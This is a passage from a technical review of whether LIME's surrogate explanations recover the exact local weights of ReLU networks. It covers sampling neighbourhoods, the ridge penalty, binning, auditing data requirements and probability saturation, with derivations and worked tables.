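Both classifiers are also easier to explain than a neural network. The log-odds of a logistic regression follow one linear formula everywhere, so samples cannot cross into a region with different weights, as they can in a network. A network can also spread its weight over hundreds of features, which leaves no short list of features to recover.

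In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) went beyond measuring recall. They used models whose log-odds are a sum of terms, one for each feature, and took these terms as the true importance scores. They then compared LIME, SHAP and a permutation method with these scores on 20 datasets. In a logistic regression, each term is the feature's weight multiplied by its value, so these scores also have different units from the exact weights. Most neural networks lack this additive structure, so the test again excludes them.

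### The OpenBox tests on small image networks

In 2018, Chu and colleagues compared LIME with the exact classifiers of real ReLU networks. They used their two small Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained to tell ankle boots from bags and the other to tell coats from pullovers. The first pair is easy, and the network reached 99.9 per cent test accuracy, against 99.7 per cent for logistic regression. On coats and pullovers, the network reached 86.8 per cent and logistic regression 83.9 per cent. LIME was too slow to explain all 6,000 test images of each pair within 24 hours, so Chu and colleagues sampled 600.

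The first test compared the probability that LIME's surrogate predicted for each image with the network's own. The two differed somewhat on boots and bags and greatly on coats and pullovers. Some of LIME's predictions fell below 0 or above 1. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image.

OpenBox rewrites the network's own calculation as $Wx + b$, so it must return the same probabilities unless the code has a bug. The perfect match is therefore not an experimental finding. LIME's impossible probabilities are only weak evidence that its weights are wrong, because any linear function fitted to a probability will leave the range from 0 to 1 somewhere, and it can still have weights in the right proportions. The large gaps on coats and pullovers show that the surrogate fitted poorly, but they do not measure the error in its weights.

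In the second test, Chu and colleagues set each image's top-weighted pixels to zero, using LIME's ranking and then OpenBox's, and recorded CPP and NLCI. On both pairs, altering OpenBox's pixels always changed the probability more on average and changed more labels. OpenBox's advantage was greater for boots and bags, where most of the probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left LIME little variation to fit.

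They ran this test on the versions of the networks with non-negative, sparse weights, which are unusually close to linear. In each network, a single region contained over 98 per cent of the training images, so the exact weights are more likely to remain valid after large changes. This gives them an advantage in an alteration test.

But having nearly all the data follow one formula should have helped LIME as well, because a wide neighbourhood then does less harm. LIME's worse ranking therefore probably came from something else, such as fitting probabilities, the penalty or too few samples. The paper names the public LIME code but gives no kernel width or sample size, so we cannot tell which.

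Chu and colleagues also measured consistency by comparing the explanations of neighbouring images. They did not report the distance between LIME's weights and the exact ones.

### The OpenAPI tests of LIME's weights

Cong and colleagues made that comparison a year later, using the same ReLU networks and logistic model trees on which they had counted OpenAPI's iterations. They obtained the exact weights from OpenBox for the networks and from the classifier in the relevant leaf for the trees.

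| Classifier | Fashion-MNIST test accuracy | MNIST test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 86.5% | 97.1% |
| Logistic model tree | 87.0% | 94.9% |

They explained 1,000 test images from each dataset. To make LIME comparable with the reference, they changed it to fit the log-odds of each pair of classes and averaged the weights over the rival classes, as in the definition of $D_c$. One version used ordinary linear regression and the other used ridge regression. Both sampled at a fixed perturbation distance $h$ of $10^{-2}$, $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-8}$, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

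Three measures separate bad samples from bad fits. Region difference (RD) is 0 for an image if all its samples lie in the input's linear region and 1 if any sample lies outside. Weight difference (WD) is the average L1 distance between the exact weights at the input and those at the samples,

$$\mathrm{WD} = \frac{1}{(C-1)\,|S|} \sum_{c' \neq c}\, \sum_{i \in S} \bigl\lVert D^{0}_{c,c'} - D^{i}_{c,c'} \bigr\rVert_1$$

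where $S$ is the set of samples, $C$ the number of classes, $D^0$ the exact weights at the input and $D^i$ those at sample $i$. If RD is 1 but WD is small, some samples crossed a border without the weights changing much. Neither measure involves the surrogate. The third, L1Dist, is the L1 distance between the explanation's weights and the exact $D_c$.

Samples crossed fewer borders as $h$ shrank, and the average RD eventually fell to zero, at a distance that depended on the classifier. At $h = 10^{-4}$, ZOO, a finite-difference method that estimates each derivative from a pair of nearby queries, had an average RD of 0 on the trees, 0.005 on the Fashion-MNIST network and 0.01 on the MNIST network. This means that 0.5 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST images and 1 per cent of the MNIST images still had at least one sample in the wrong region.

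Good samples did not guarantee good weights:

| Method | L1Dist from the exact weights |
|---|---|
| LIME with linear regression | much smaller than with ridge; rises sharply when h is too large, and rises again when h is extremely small |
| LIME with ridge regression | large on every dataset |
| OpenAPI | smallest on every dataset |

At very small distances, the ridge version returned a nearly constant function because the penalty outweighed the tiny changes in the samples. Its weights were close to zero, so its L1Dist was about $\lVert D_c \rVert_1$, the value for an explanation that gives every pixel a weight of zero. By then all its samples could be in the correct region, in which case the error came entirely from the fit. The linear version has no penalty, but when $h$ is extremely small, rounding errors in the probabilities overwhelm the differences between samples.

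OpenAPI's RD and WD are zero partly because its stopping rule accepts a sample only if all the sample's equations agree. The experiment is still a check that the rule works in floating-point arithmetic on a real network.

The results for LIME are more informative. Linear regression on log-odds can get close to a network's exact weights if $h$ suits the network and the image. The package's default penalty can ruin the result even when every sample is in the right place. But Cong and colleagues tested only three distances, and the last two are four orders of magnitude apart, so LIME might have done better at a distance between them. They also plot the errors on a logarithmic scale without tabulating them, so it is hard to tell how large a typical error is relative to the weights.

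The version of LIME they tested is very different from the one most people run, which greys out whole patches of a picture and fits a probability. A separate alteration test included the original version of LIME. The test changed up to 200 of the 784 pixels, setting those with positive weights to 0 and those with negative weights to 1. LIME did worse than most of the gradient-based methods, and OpenAPI did best most of the time. Saliency maps came last, almost inevitably, because they discard the sign of the gradient and the test uses the sign to decide which way to change each pixel.

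In both papers, the researchers tested their own method on small greyscale images and fully connected networks. The reference they chose also suits their methods, because OpenBox and OpenAPI compute exactly the weights that define a perfect score.

### Few later tests use exact weights

Few papers from 2025 or 2026 seem to check a surrogate against a network's exact weights. The papers discussed above score the surrogate's predictions instead.

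The closest later test is an undated manuscript by Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 20 units on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 attributes and 1,000 records. They varied a penalty on the weights to produce networks with 11 to 634 linear regions. For 50 test records, they compared the exact local weights with the explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses weighted regression.

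Agreement fell as the number of regions rose. At 634 regions, LIME's rank agreement on the top five features was 0.128 and KernelSHAP's was 0.188, so on average each method put the right feature in fewer than one of the five positions. Random rankings of 20 features would score 0.05.

The result is striking but has two weaknesses. The networks began to overfit at around 150 regions, so the worst scores come from overfitted networks that should not be deployed. The experiments also used both explainers' default implementations. LIME's default weights refer to quartile bins, and SHAP values measure contributions relative to a baseline, so some of the disagreement with the exact weights may come from the difference in units.

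The same manuscript reports much better agreement for ReLU networks with a fixed penalty on ten datasets, five of them for regression. It measures agreement with a weighted Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1 that gives the top features more influence. LIME's values ranged from 0.56 on census data to 0.998 on aquatic toxicity, with 0.867 on German Credit. LIME can therefore rank features well or badly for the same type of network.

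### How much data an outside auditor needs

All these tests require either the network's weights or the ability to query it on any chosen input, and a rejected loan applicant has neither. A group of applicants could pool their decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent with each other. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many applicants this would take.

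They treat a local explanation as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around the input and $g_x$ a simple classifier meant to match the real classifier $f$ there. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the two disagree,

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\bigr]$$

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. The data cover $n$ randomly drawn people and include the decision and explanation for each.

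What matters most is the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. If a region holds one person in a million, the auditor needs about a million records to expect even one other person in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling weak evidence from many regions does not get round this in general. For any auditor there is a classifier and an explainer on which the estimate fails with probability at least one-third when

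$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1 \epsilon}}$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants and $\epsilon$ is the larger of two error tolerances, $\epsilon_1$ on the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ on the estimated share. For small $\epsilon$ the requirement grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. They also give an auditing procedure that succeeds with about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

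records, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each region holds at least 0.1 per cent of the population and both $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_1$ are 0.1, the second term alone is 10 million.

Exact explanations can be just as hard to audit in this way. The exact local classifier has zero loss in its region, but in the credit network that Sudjianto and colleagues analyzed, most applicants are alone in their regions, so there are no other applicants to check it against.

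In high dimensions, an accurate local explanation may cover almost none of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere that uses a ball as its region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion. Real data need not look like this, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect image explanations to be similarly local.

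An explanation can also pass the audit with the wrong weights. The worked network always chooses the first class within 0.35 of (1, 0.5). An explanation with weights (4, 2) and the network's constant of −1 does too, so its local loss there is zero, even though it reverses the importance of the two features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a low local loss necessary but not sufficient for trust.

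Their lower bound depends on the auditor's limited access. OpenAPI recovers the exact weights from far less data because it chooses its own inputs and receives probabilities instead of decisions. An auditor who has the network's weights needs no other people's records. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that regulators would have to appoint an auditor with more access to the model.

Companies may resist handing over their models. *ExpProof* (2025) partly addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a provider prove it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model. The paper measures the fidelity of its LIME explanations by how closely their predictions match the model's. For neural networks, this similarity rose when the number of samples increased from 300 to 5,000. A valid proof would stop a provider from inventing an explanation, but LIME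 can still return the wrong weights even when it is run correctly.

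## How the sampling neighbourhood distorts the fit

LIME's weights converge as the number of perturbed samples grows, but the values they converge to can still differ from the exact weights. Binning changes these values, and so does a neighbourhood that covers several linear regions. The ridge penalty adds an error that more samples would eventually remove, but in a small neighbourhood this can take billions of samples.

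### What LIME converges to on a linear model

A model that is linear everywhere makes a good first test, because no sample can land in a region with different weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients that tabular LIME approaches on such a model. Their version of LIME draws column $j$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\tau$, bins each column at its quantiles and uses no penalty. It gives a sample $z$ the weight

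$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - x \rVert^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the input and $\nu$ the kernel width. A normal density multiplied by this kernel is again a normal density, up to a constant. The weighted samples in column $j$ therefore behave like unweighted draws from a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\tilde\mu_j = \frac{\nu^2 \mu_j + \tau^2 x_j}{\nu^2 + \tau^2}, \qquad \tilde\tau^2 = \frac{\nu^2 \tau^2}{\nu^2 + \tau^2}$$

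A small width puts this mean close to the input, and a large one puts it close to the mean of the column.

Let the input's bin in column $j$ run from $q_j^-$ to $q_j^+$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The theorem needs two more quantities. One is the probability that a draw from the new distribution lands in the bin,

$$\alpha_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_j^+ - \tilde\mu_j}{\tilde\tau}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_j^- - \tilde\mu_j}{\tilde\tau}\right)$$

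and the other compares the density at the two ends of the bin,

$$\theta_j = \frac{\tilde\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \left[ \exp\!\left(-\frac{(q_j^+ - \tilde\mu_j)^2}{2\tilde\tau^2}\right) - \exp\!\left(-\frac{(q_j^- - \tilde\mu_j)^2}{2\tilde\tau^2}\right) \right]$$

For a linear model $f(z) = a \cdot z + b$, LIME's coefficient for feature $j$ then tends to

$$\beta_j = \frac{-\theta_j}{\alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j)}\; a_j$$

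Here $a_j$ is the partial derivative, and the factor multiplying it depends only on the column's distribution, the bin and the width. With probability at least $1 - \eta$, the coefficients fitted to $n$ samples lie within a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)/n}$ of these limits. Quadrupling $n$ halves that bound but does not change $\beta_j$.

The surrogate receives only a 1 or a 0 for each feature, so its coefficient is the average output with the feature inside the bin minus the average output with it outside. The weighted mean of the feature is $\tilde\mu_j - \theta_j/\alpha_j$ inside the bin and $\tilde\mu_j + \theta_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ outside it. The factor is the first mean minus the second.

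Suppose that a feature follows a standard normal distribution, the model gives it a weight of 1 and the input's value is 0.5. With quartile bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to 0.674. The theorem gives these coefficients:

| Kernel width ν | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.695 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| very large | 0.43 |

The model's weight is 1 throughout, but LIME's coefficient can be positive, negative or zero. At small kernel widths, the weighted samples cluster around 0.5, and most of those outside the bin lie just past its nearer end, at 0.674. The mean output is then higher outside the bin than inside, so being in the bin appears to lower the output.

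Garreau and von Luxburg show the same effect on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with ten features. At a width of 1, the limiting coefficients of the first two features are about 11.4 and −4.1, although their weights in the model are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappears from the explanation. The other eight features, which the model does not use, correctly get coefficients of zero. In summarising the theorem, the paper describes the coefficients as proportional to the partial derivatives, but the constant differs between features, so the coefficients cannot rank the features reliably.

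### Why the surrogate misses the prediction it explains

The theorem also gives the surrogate's prediction at the input, where every interpretable feature equals 1. Adding the intercept and all the coefficients yields

$$\hat f(x) = f(\tilde\mu) - \sum_j \frac{a_j \theta_j}{\alpha_j}$$

which is the model's output at the average of the weighted samples in the input's box (the set of inputs that fall in the same bin as $x$ on every feature). The surrogate has to make one prediction for the whole box. It is right at the input only if the input happens to lie at that average or the errors from different features cancel. In the example above with a width of 1, the average inside the bin is 0.33 and the input is 0.5, so the surrogate's prediction is 0.17 too low.

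*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* also reports that LIME systematically fails to reproduce the model's output at the input being explained, and proposes explainers that must match it exactly. This requirement removes the error at that input but determines only one combination of the explainer's weights.

### The package's default weights

The theorem uses the ordinary distance between a sample and the input. The LIME package instead counts the columns in which their bins differ. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg analyse this default for any bounded model, again without a penalty. As before, the limit is a difference between two averages,

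$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the input's bin}] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in another bin}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the weighted samples.

For a linear model, the coefficient is $a_j$ times the difference between the feature's mean in the input's bin and the average of its means in the other bins. It does not depend on the kernel width. In the standard normal example, the coefficient is 0.43 at every width if the draws within each bin follow the same normal distribution.

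The choice of bins still affects the coefficients. If a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and an input just above zero gets a coefficient of 3.33 times the model's weight. With five bins, the same input falls in the middle bin, whose mean is zero, and the other four means also average zero, so the coefficient is zero however large the model's weight is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a linear model with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

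For nonlinear models the width matters again, and it can reverse a sign. Suppose that having feature 1 in the input's bin raises the output by 1 when feature 2 is in its own bin too, and lowers it by 1 otherwise. LIME averages the two effects. If $s$ is the share of the weight on samples where feature 2 matches the input, the coefficient of feature 1 is $2s - 1$. With quartile bins,

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

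so the coefficient is close to 1 at very small widths, crosses zero at a width of 0.675 and is −0.32 at the package's default for two columns, 1.06. A user with the default settings would conclude that feature 1 counts against the class, although its effect near the input is positive.

Changing the width can also change a coefficient's sign on real data. Garreau and von Luxburg found one such feature for a kernel regressor trained on wine data. Amoukou and Brunel explained a random forest trained on the German Credit data twice, first with the width set to the median distance between records and then with half that width, and a fifth of the coefficients changed sign.

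Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths because the coefficients then stop depending on the width, and they consider the default satisfactory. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* objects that the default is too large to be local. Both points have merit, but a coefficient can be stable because it describes the whole dataset, so the second matters more to a user who wants the weights at the input.

The switching model from Amoukou and Brunel's criticism of Shapley values shows how little the default kernel localises the fit. The model uses features 3 and 4 only when feature 6 is positive. Suppose feature 6 has a median of zero and is negative at the input, so the model ignores features 3 and 4 there. Without distance weighting, half of the samples would have a positive feature 6. With six columns and the default width, those samples still hold 48 per cent of the weight, so feature 4 gets almost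 half the coefficient it would have if the model used it everywhere.

Amoukou and Brunel also ran LIME on this model and report non-zero weights for features 1 and 3, although the model coefficients they list for both features are zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's weight for a feature the model never uses tends to zero as the number of samples grows. Unless the listed coefficients are a misprint, the reported weights must therefore be sampling noise, and the test does not isolate the neighbourhood error.

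Counting bins can also give weight to a feature that has no effect near the input. Suppose a model with two features is flat except for a bump inside one box. An input far from the bump that shares only the box's bin on feature 1 still gets a positive coefficient for that feature. At the default width, this coefficient is 64 per cent as large as the one for an input inside the box, although the exact weights at the distant input are zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls locality a modelling assumption about which perturbations should stand in for nearby counterfactuals. Here, the assumption is that a sample is close to the input if they share one bin.

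The default limit also depends only on which bins the input falls into, so all inputs in a box get the same explanation, even if the network has hundreds of linear regions there.

### Samples from several regions

Turning binning off removes the errors above, and fitting the log-odds lets us compare the surrogate directly with a ReLU network's exact weights. But the samples may still lie in several linear regions, each with its own exact weights. For normally distributed samples, the least-squares weights equal the average of the exact weights over the samples, which is why C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree. Each region's weights count in proportion to the region's share of the weighted samples.

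Consider the worked network again at the input (1, 0.5), where the exact weights are (2, 4). Beyond the border $x_1 = x_2$ they are (3, 3). Suppose that the training data have a mean of (1, 1.5), on the far side of that border, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each column. With binning off, the package centres its samples there by default. With unlimited samples and no penalty, the fit is as follows:

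| Kernel width | Weighted samples beyond the border | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04% | (2.00, 4.00) |
| 0.2 | 8% | (2.08, 3.92) |
| 0.5 | 50% | (2.50, 3.50) |
| 1 | 68% | (2.68, 3.32) |
| 2 | 74% | (2.74, 3.26) |
| no distance weighting | 76% | (2.76, 3.24) |

If a share $s$ of the sample weight lies beyond the border, the fit is $(2 + s,\ 4 - s)$, apart from a tiny correction for samples that switch off the first hidden unit. The package's default width for two columns is 1.06 standard deviations, or 0.53 in these units. At this width, LIME returns (2.52, 3.48), roughly the midpoint between the two regions' weights.

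Prediction fidelity barely reflects this distortion. At a width of 0.5, half of the weighted samples come from the wrong region, but the surrogate still has an $R^2$ of 0.990. This is because most of the variation in the log-odds comes from $x_1 + x_2$, which has a weight of 3 in both regions.

Centring the samples on the input, with the same spread and no distance weighting, reduces the share of samples beyond this border from 76 to 24 per cent. This improves the fit to (2.19, 3.71), which is C-LIME's result from the earlier comparison. Only a smaller neighbourhood would bring the fit closer to (2, 4).

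How small the width should be is an open question in practice. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that smaller widths recovered the structure of simulated data more clearly, but notes that users have no widely accepted criterion for choosing a width when the structure is unknown. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) tried to choose the width by performance. On a random forest trained to separate two interlocking half-moons, reducing the width from the default brought LIME's boundary closer to the forest's local boundary, but the two still did not match. *OptiLIME* (2020) balances $R^2$ against instability for each input, but neither quantity measures how far the surrogate's weights are from the exact ones.

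### What the ridge penalty removes

The obvious way to keep the samples in one region is to shrink the neighbourhood, but then the ridge penalty takes over. Write $S_j$ for the weighted sum of squared deviations of feature $j$ from its weighted mean $\bar z_j$,

$$S_j = \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(z_j - \bar z_j)^2$$

and $C_j$ for the corresponding sum of products with the classifier's output. If the features are uncorrelated in the weighted sample, the regression splits into one problem per feature. Least squares gives the slope $C_j/S_j$ and ridge regression gives $C_j/(S_j + \lambda)$, so

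$$w_j^{\text{ridge}} = \frac{S_j}{S_j + \lambda}\; w_j^{\text{least squares}}$$

With 1,000 samples of weight 1, $S_j$ is 1,000 times the squared spread. The default penalty, $\lambda = 1$, then has these effects:

| Spread of the samples | S | Share of the slope that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

At a spread of 0.0001, the surrogate would need about 10 billion samples to keep 99 per cent of the slope. This loss of slope made the surrogates nearly constant in Cong and colleagues' tests of OpenAPI.

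If all the features have the same spread and are uncorrelated, ridge shrinks every weight by the same factor. The ranking and cosine similarity stay perfect, but the L1 distance approaches that of an all-zero explanation as the shrinkage grows. If the spreads are unequal, the ranking can change too. For example, if two features had equal exact weights but spreads of 0.1 and 0.01, the first would appear ten times as important.

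Correlated features cause a less obvious distortion. Ridge shrinks the weights most in the directions where the samples vary least. Suppose that all 1,000 samples lie in the input's region of the worked network, with a spread of 0.1 in both features and a correlation of 0.98. The samples vary widely in $x_1 + x_2$ and very little in $x_1 - x_2$. Ridge therefore keeps 95 per cent of the average of the two weights but only 17 per cent of the difference between them, so the weights change from (2, 4) to (2.69, 3.02). A user might mistake this change for the effect of samples from the neighbouring region.

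A narrow kernel reduces $S_j$ because fewer samples keep any weight, and those that do are closer together. With 5,000 samples of ten independent, standardised columns and the input at the mean, ridge keeps 99.9 per cent of each slope at the default width of 2.37 and 99 per cent at a width of 1. It keeps 24 per cent at 0.5 and 0.2 per cent at 0.3.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) runs LIME with a ridge surrogate, 200 normally distributed samples and a small kernel width, 0.1, "to preserve locality". If the noise also had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the penalty were 1, the surrogate would keep about 3 per cent of each slope on a table with ten features. The actual loss depends on the study's noise and penalty, but anyone using such settings should check it.

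### Why LIME degenerates at small widths

*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports this collapse in tabular LIME with binning off, used to explain a random forest trained on wine data. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, and raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. With the narrow kernel, nearly all of the weight was on the input itself, which LIME includes among its samples, and a single point cannot determine a slope.

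This leaves the fit with very little information, and the penalty then pulls the coefficients to zero. Without a penalty, the few samples that still have any weight would determine some slopes, though probably poor ones. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* needs a similar correction. Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients tend to zero as the width does, but their formula for linear models doesn't contain the width. They derive that formula as a limit without the penalty, whereas their experiments use $\lambda = 1$, and they acknowledge that the penalty starts to matter at small widths. The penalty therefore most likely causes the vanishing coefficients in their plots.

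Gaudel and colleagues trace the degeneration to LIME's habit of drawing its samples first and weighting them afterwards, which wastes nearly all of them when the kernel is narrow. Their correction, S-LIME, draws equally weighted samples at the scale the user wants. For tables it adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input. For images it fades each patch slightly towards black instead of hiding it, by multiplying the patch by a random number between $1-\sigma$ and 1. (GLIME, another variant of LIME, also moves the weighting into the sampling.)

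As $\sigma$ shrinks, S-LIME's weights approach the gradient of the classifier's output, provided that the output is differentiable at the input and the explanation may use every feature. For tabular data and a surrogate fitted to log-odds, that gradient is the exact explanation $D$. For an image patch, it is the exact quantity for a masked patch from the last section, with black as the replacement value. S-LIME doesn't hide whole patches, so its samples need not leave the input's region. Its published objective has no ridge penalty. With 1,000 samples and $\sigma = 0.01$, a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 1$ would again shrink each slope by 91 per cent.

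S-LIME recovered all the features used by a logistic regression on the Compas criminal-justice data, while LIME recovered 52 per cent. For a ResNet on the FordA time series, the average $R^2$ was 0.73 for S-LIME and 0.10 for LIME. For VGG16 on MNIST images, it was 0.56 for S-LIME and 0.57 for LIME. Each method used the neighbourhood that maximised its own score. Because a smaller neighbourhood is easier to fit, this somewhat favours S-LIME in the $R^2$ comparison, but not in the recall comparison on Compas.

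The best $\sigma$ also varied between inputs. For three time series explained on the same ResNet, $R^2$ peaked at $\sigma$ values of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so a single width for a whole dataset would be far too wide for some inputs. Very small widths do not suit every model or data type. A decision tree or random forest has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so S-LIME gives an empty explanation for these models. S-LIME also does not apply to text, because a sentence with 1 per cent of a word removed is not a valid input to a classifier.

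With yes-or-no features, narrow neighbourhoods generally require more samples, because a feature that keeps its value in nearly every sample hardly varies, which makes its effect hard to estimate. For one of its own explainers, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* derives a guarantee whose required sample size grows 1.6-fold when samples keep each feature with probability 0.73 and 31-fold when they keep it with probability 0.95. The paper notes that the bound is loose, but the required sample size clearly rises as the neighbourhood narrows.

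### Finding out which error is at work

A user with access to the network can tell these errors apart. They start by turning binning off, centring the samples on the input and fitting the surrogate to the log-odds.

1. Fit the surrogate at several widths, for example from 1 standard deviation down to 0.001 in factors of ten. Draw new samples at each scale instead of narrowing the kernel on old ones.
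2. Refit each sample with the penalty set to zero. This needs at least one more sample than there are features, and preferably many more. If the weights grow substantially, the penalty was shrinking them.
3. Run the samples through the network and count how many share the input's activation pattern. If many do not, the surrogate is averaging over regions.
4. Look for a range of widths over which the unpenalised weights stay constant and nearly all the samples share the pattern. Those weights should equal the gradient of the log-odds.

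On the worked network at (1, 0.5), with 1,000 equally weighted samples and sampling noise left out, the procedure would give:

| Spread | Samples sharing the pattern | Weights with λ = 1 | Weights with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | (0.18, 0.36) | (2.00, 4.00) |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | (1.82, 3.64) | (2.00, 4.00) |
| 0.5 | 75% | (2.18, 3.69) | (2.19, 3.71) |
| 1 | 55% | (1.93, 3.20) | (1.93, 3.20) |

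The penalty causes all of the error in the first two rows, and other regions cause nearly all of it in the last two. None of the four spreads gives the right answer with the default penalty. A user who varied only the width would see the weights rise and then change direction, with no sign of which values to trust.

In a large network, the third step may find no samples with the input's pattern at any practical width, because switching a single unit changes the pattern. The count then cannot distinguish a harmless crossing from a serious one. A better check is to average the exact weights over all the samples, which takes one backward pass per sample. If the samples are normally distributed and equally weighted, the difference between this average and the exact weights at the input is the error from the neighbourhood. Any large difference between the average and the surrogate's weights must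 come from the penalty or from too few samples.

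## Fitting when class probabilities are close to 0 or 1

The tests at the end of the last section fitted the surrogate to the log-odds. By default, LIME fits it to a probability, which hardly varies near the input when the classifier is very confident.

With two classes, the probability $p$ of the first depends only on the log-odds $z$, so the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

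The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both classes are equally likely and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Once the classifier is confident, each further unit of log-odds divides the factor by about 2.7.

Suppose we multiply the last layer of the worked network by five, so that the log-odds become $15h_1 - 5h_2 - 5$. No decision changes, because the log-odds keep their sign. The linear regions also stay the same, because the hidden units do. At the input (1, 0.5) the two networks compare as follows:

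| | Original network | Log-odds × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 15 |
| Probability of the first class | 0.953 | 0.9999997 |
| Exact weights | (2, 4) | (10, 20) |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.090, 0.181) | (0.000003, 0.000006) |

The exact weights grow fivefold, while the slopes available to a surrogate of the probability shrink by a factor of about 30,000.

### What a penalty does to a flat surface

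LIME's ridge penalty shrinks these small slopes by the same proportion as large ones. In the last section's formula, the ridge weight is $C_j/(S_j + \lambda)$, where the sum of products $C_j$ is proportional to the classifier's output and $S_j$ depends only on the samples. With 1,000 samples of spread 0.1, ridge therefore keeps 91 per cent of the least-squares slope in both networks.

The effect of a lasso penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss, does depend on the size of the slopes. For uncorrelated features, it moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, $\lambda/(2S_j)$, and stops at zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and $S_j = 10$, the amount is 0.05. Slopes of (0.090, 0.181) become (0.040, 0.131), which exaggerates the second feature relative to the first, and slopes of (0.000003, 0.000006) become (0, 0). The lasso step in the 2016 version of LIME avoids reducing every slope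 to zero because it adjusts the penalty until the requested number of features remains.

### What a wide neighbourhood does to it

A wider neighbourhood makes the slopes larger, but they then depend mostly on the network's behaviour away from the input. When $p$ is close to 1, $1 - p$ is almost equal to $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the log-odds, so the few samples closest to the decision boundary account for most of the variation in $p$. If the samples are normally distributed and stay in one region, the least-squares slopes are about $e^{s^2/2}$ times the gradient at the input, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $z$. In the rescaled network, a sample spread of 0.1 gives $s = 2.24$, which makes the slopes about 12 times too large. Dividing them by $p(1-p)$ at the input would give weights of about (120, 240) instead of (10, 20).

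The classifier's log-odds are linear over practically all of these samples, and a surrogate fitted to them would have an $R^2$ of 1. The usual scores for the surrogate fitted to the probabilities are therefore confusing. Its typical error is less than 0.0001, which suggests that it predicts almost perfectly, but its $R^2$ is below 0.05, which suggests that the classifier is far from linear.

With a spread of 0.5, about 9 per cent of the samples cross the decision boundary, and these samples determine the fit. With unlimited samples and no penalty, the slopes are about (0.16, 0.29), which is about 50,000 times the gradient at the input. The original network gives (0.17, 0.31), so the two networks get nearly the same explanation even though their exact weights differ by a factor of five.

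Saturation can also reverse a sign. At the input (1, −2), the exact weight of $x_1$ is negative, but its weight at the nearest part of the decision boundary is positive. The table gives the fits there for samples with a spread of 0.5, again with unlimited samples and no penalty:

| | Original network | Log-odds × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | (−1, 1) | (−5, 5) |
| Fit to the log-odds | (−0.76, 1.24) | (−3.8, 6.2) |
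| Fit to the probability | (−0.011, 0.039) | (0.003, 0.006) |

In the original network, the probability varies enough around the input for the surrogate to capture its negative slope. In the rescaled network, the probability is flat there, and the surrogate's weights come almost entirely from the decision boundary, which fewer than one in 1,000 samples cross. The fits to the log-odds differ only by the factor of five. A surrogate of a saturated probability is therefore closer to an explanation of the decision boundary than to one of the exact local classifier, but LIME's output doesn't indicate this.

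### With several classes the direction can change too

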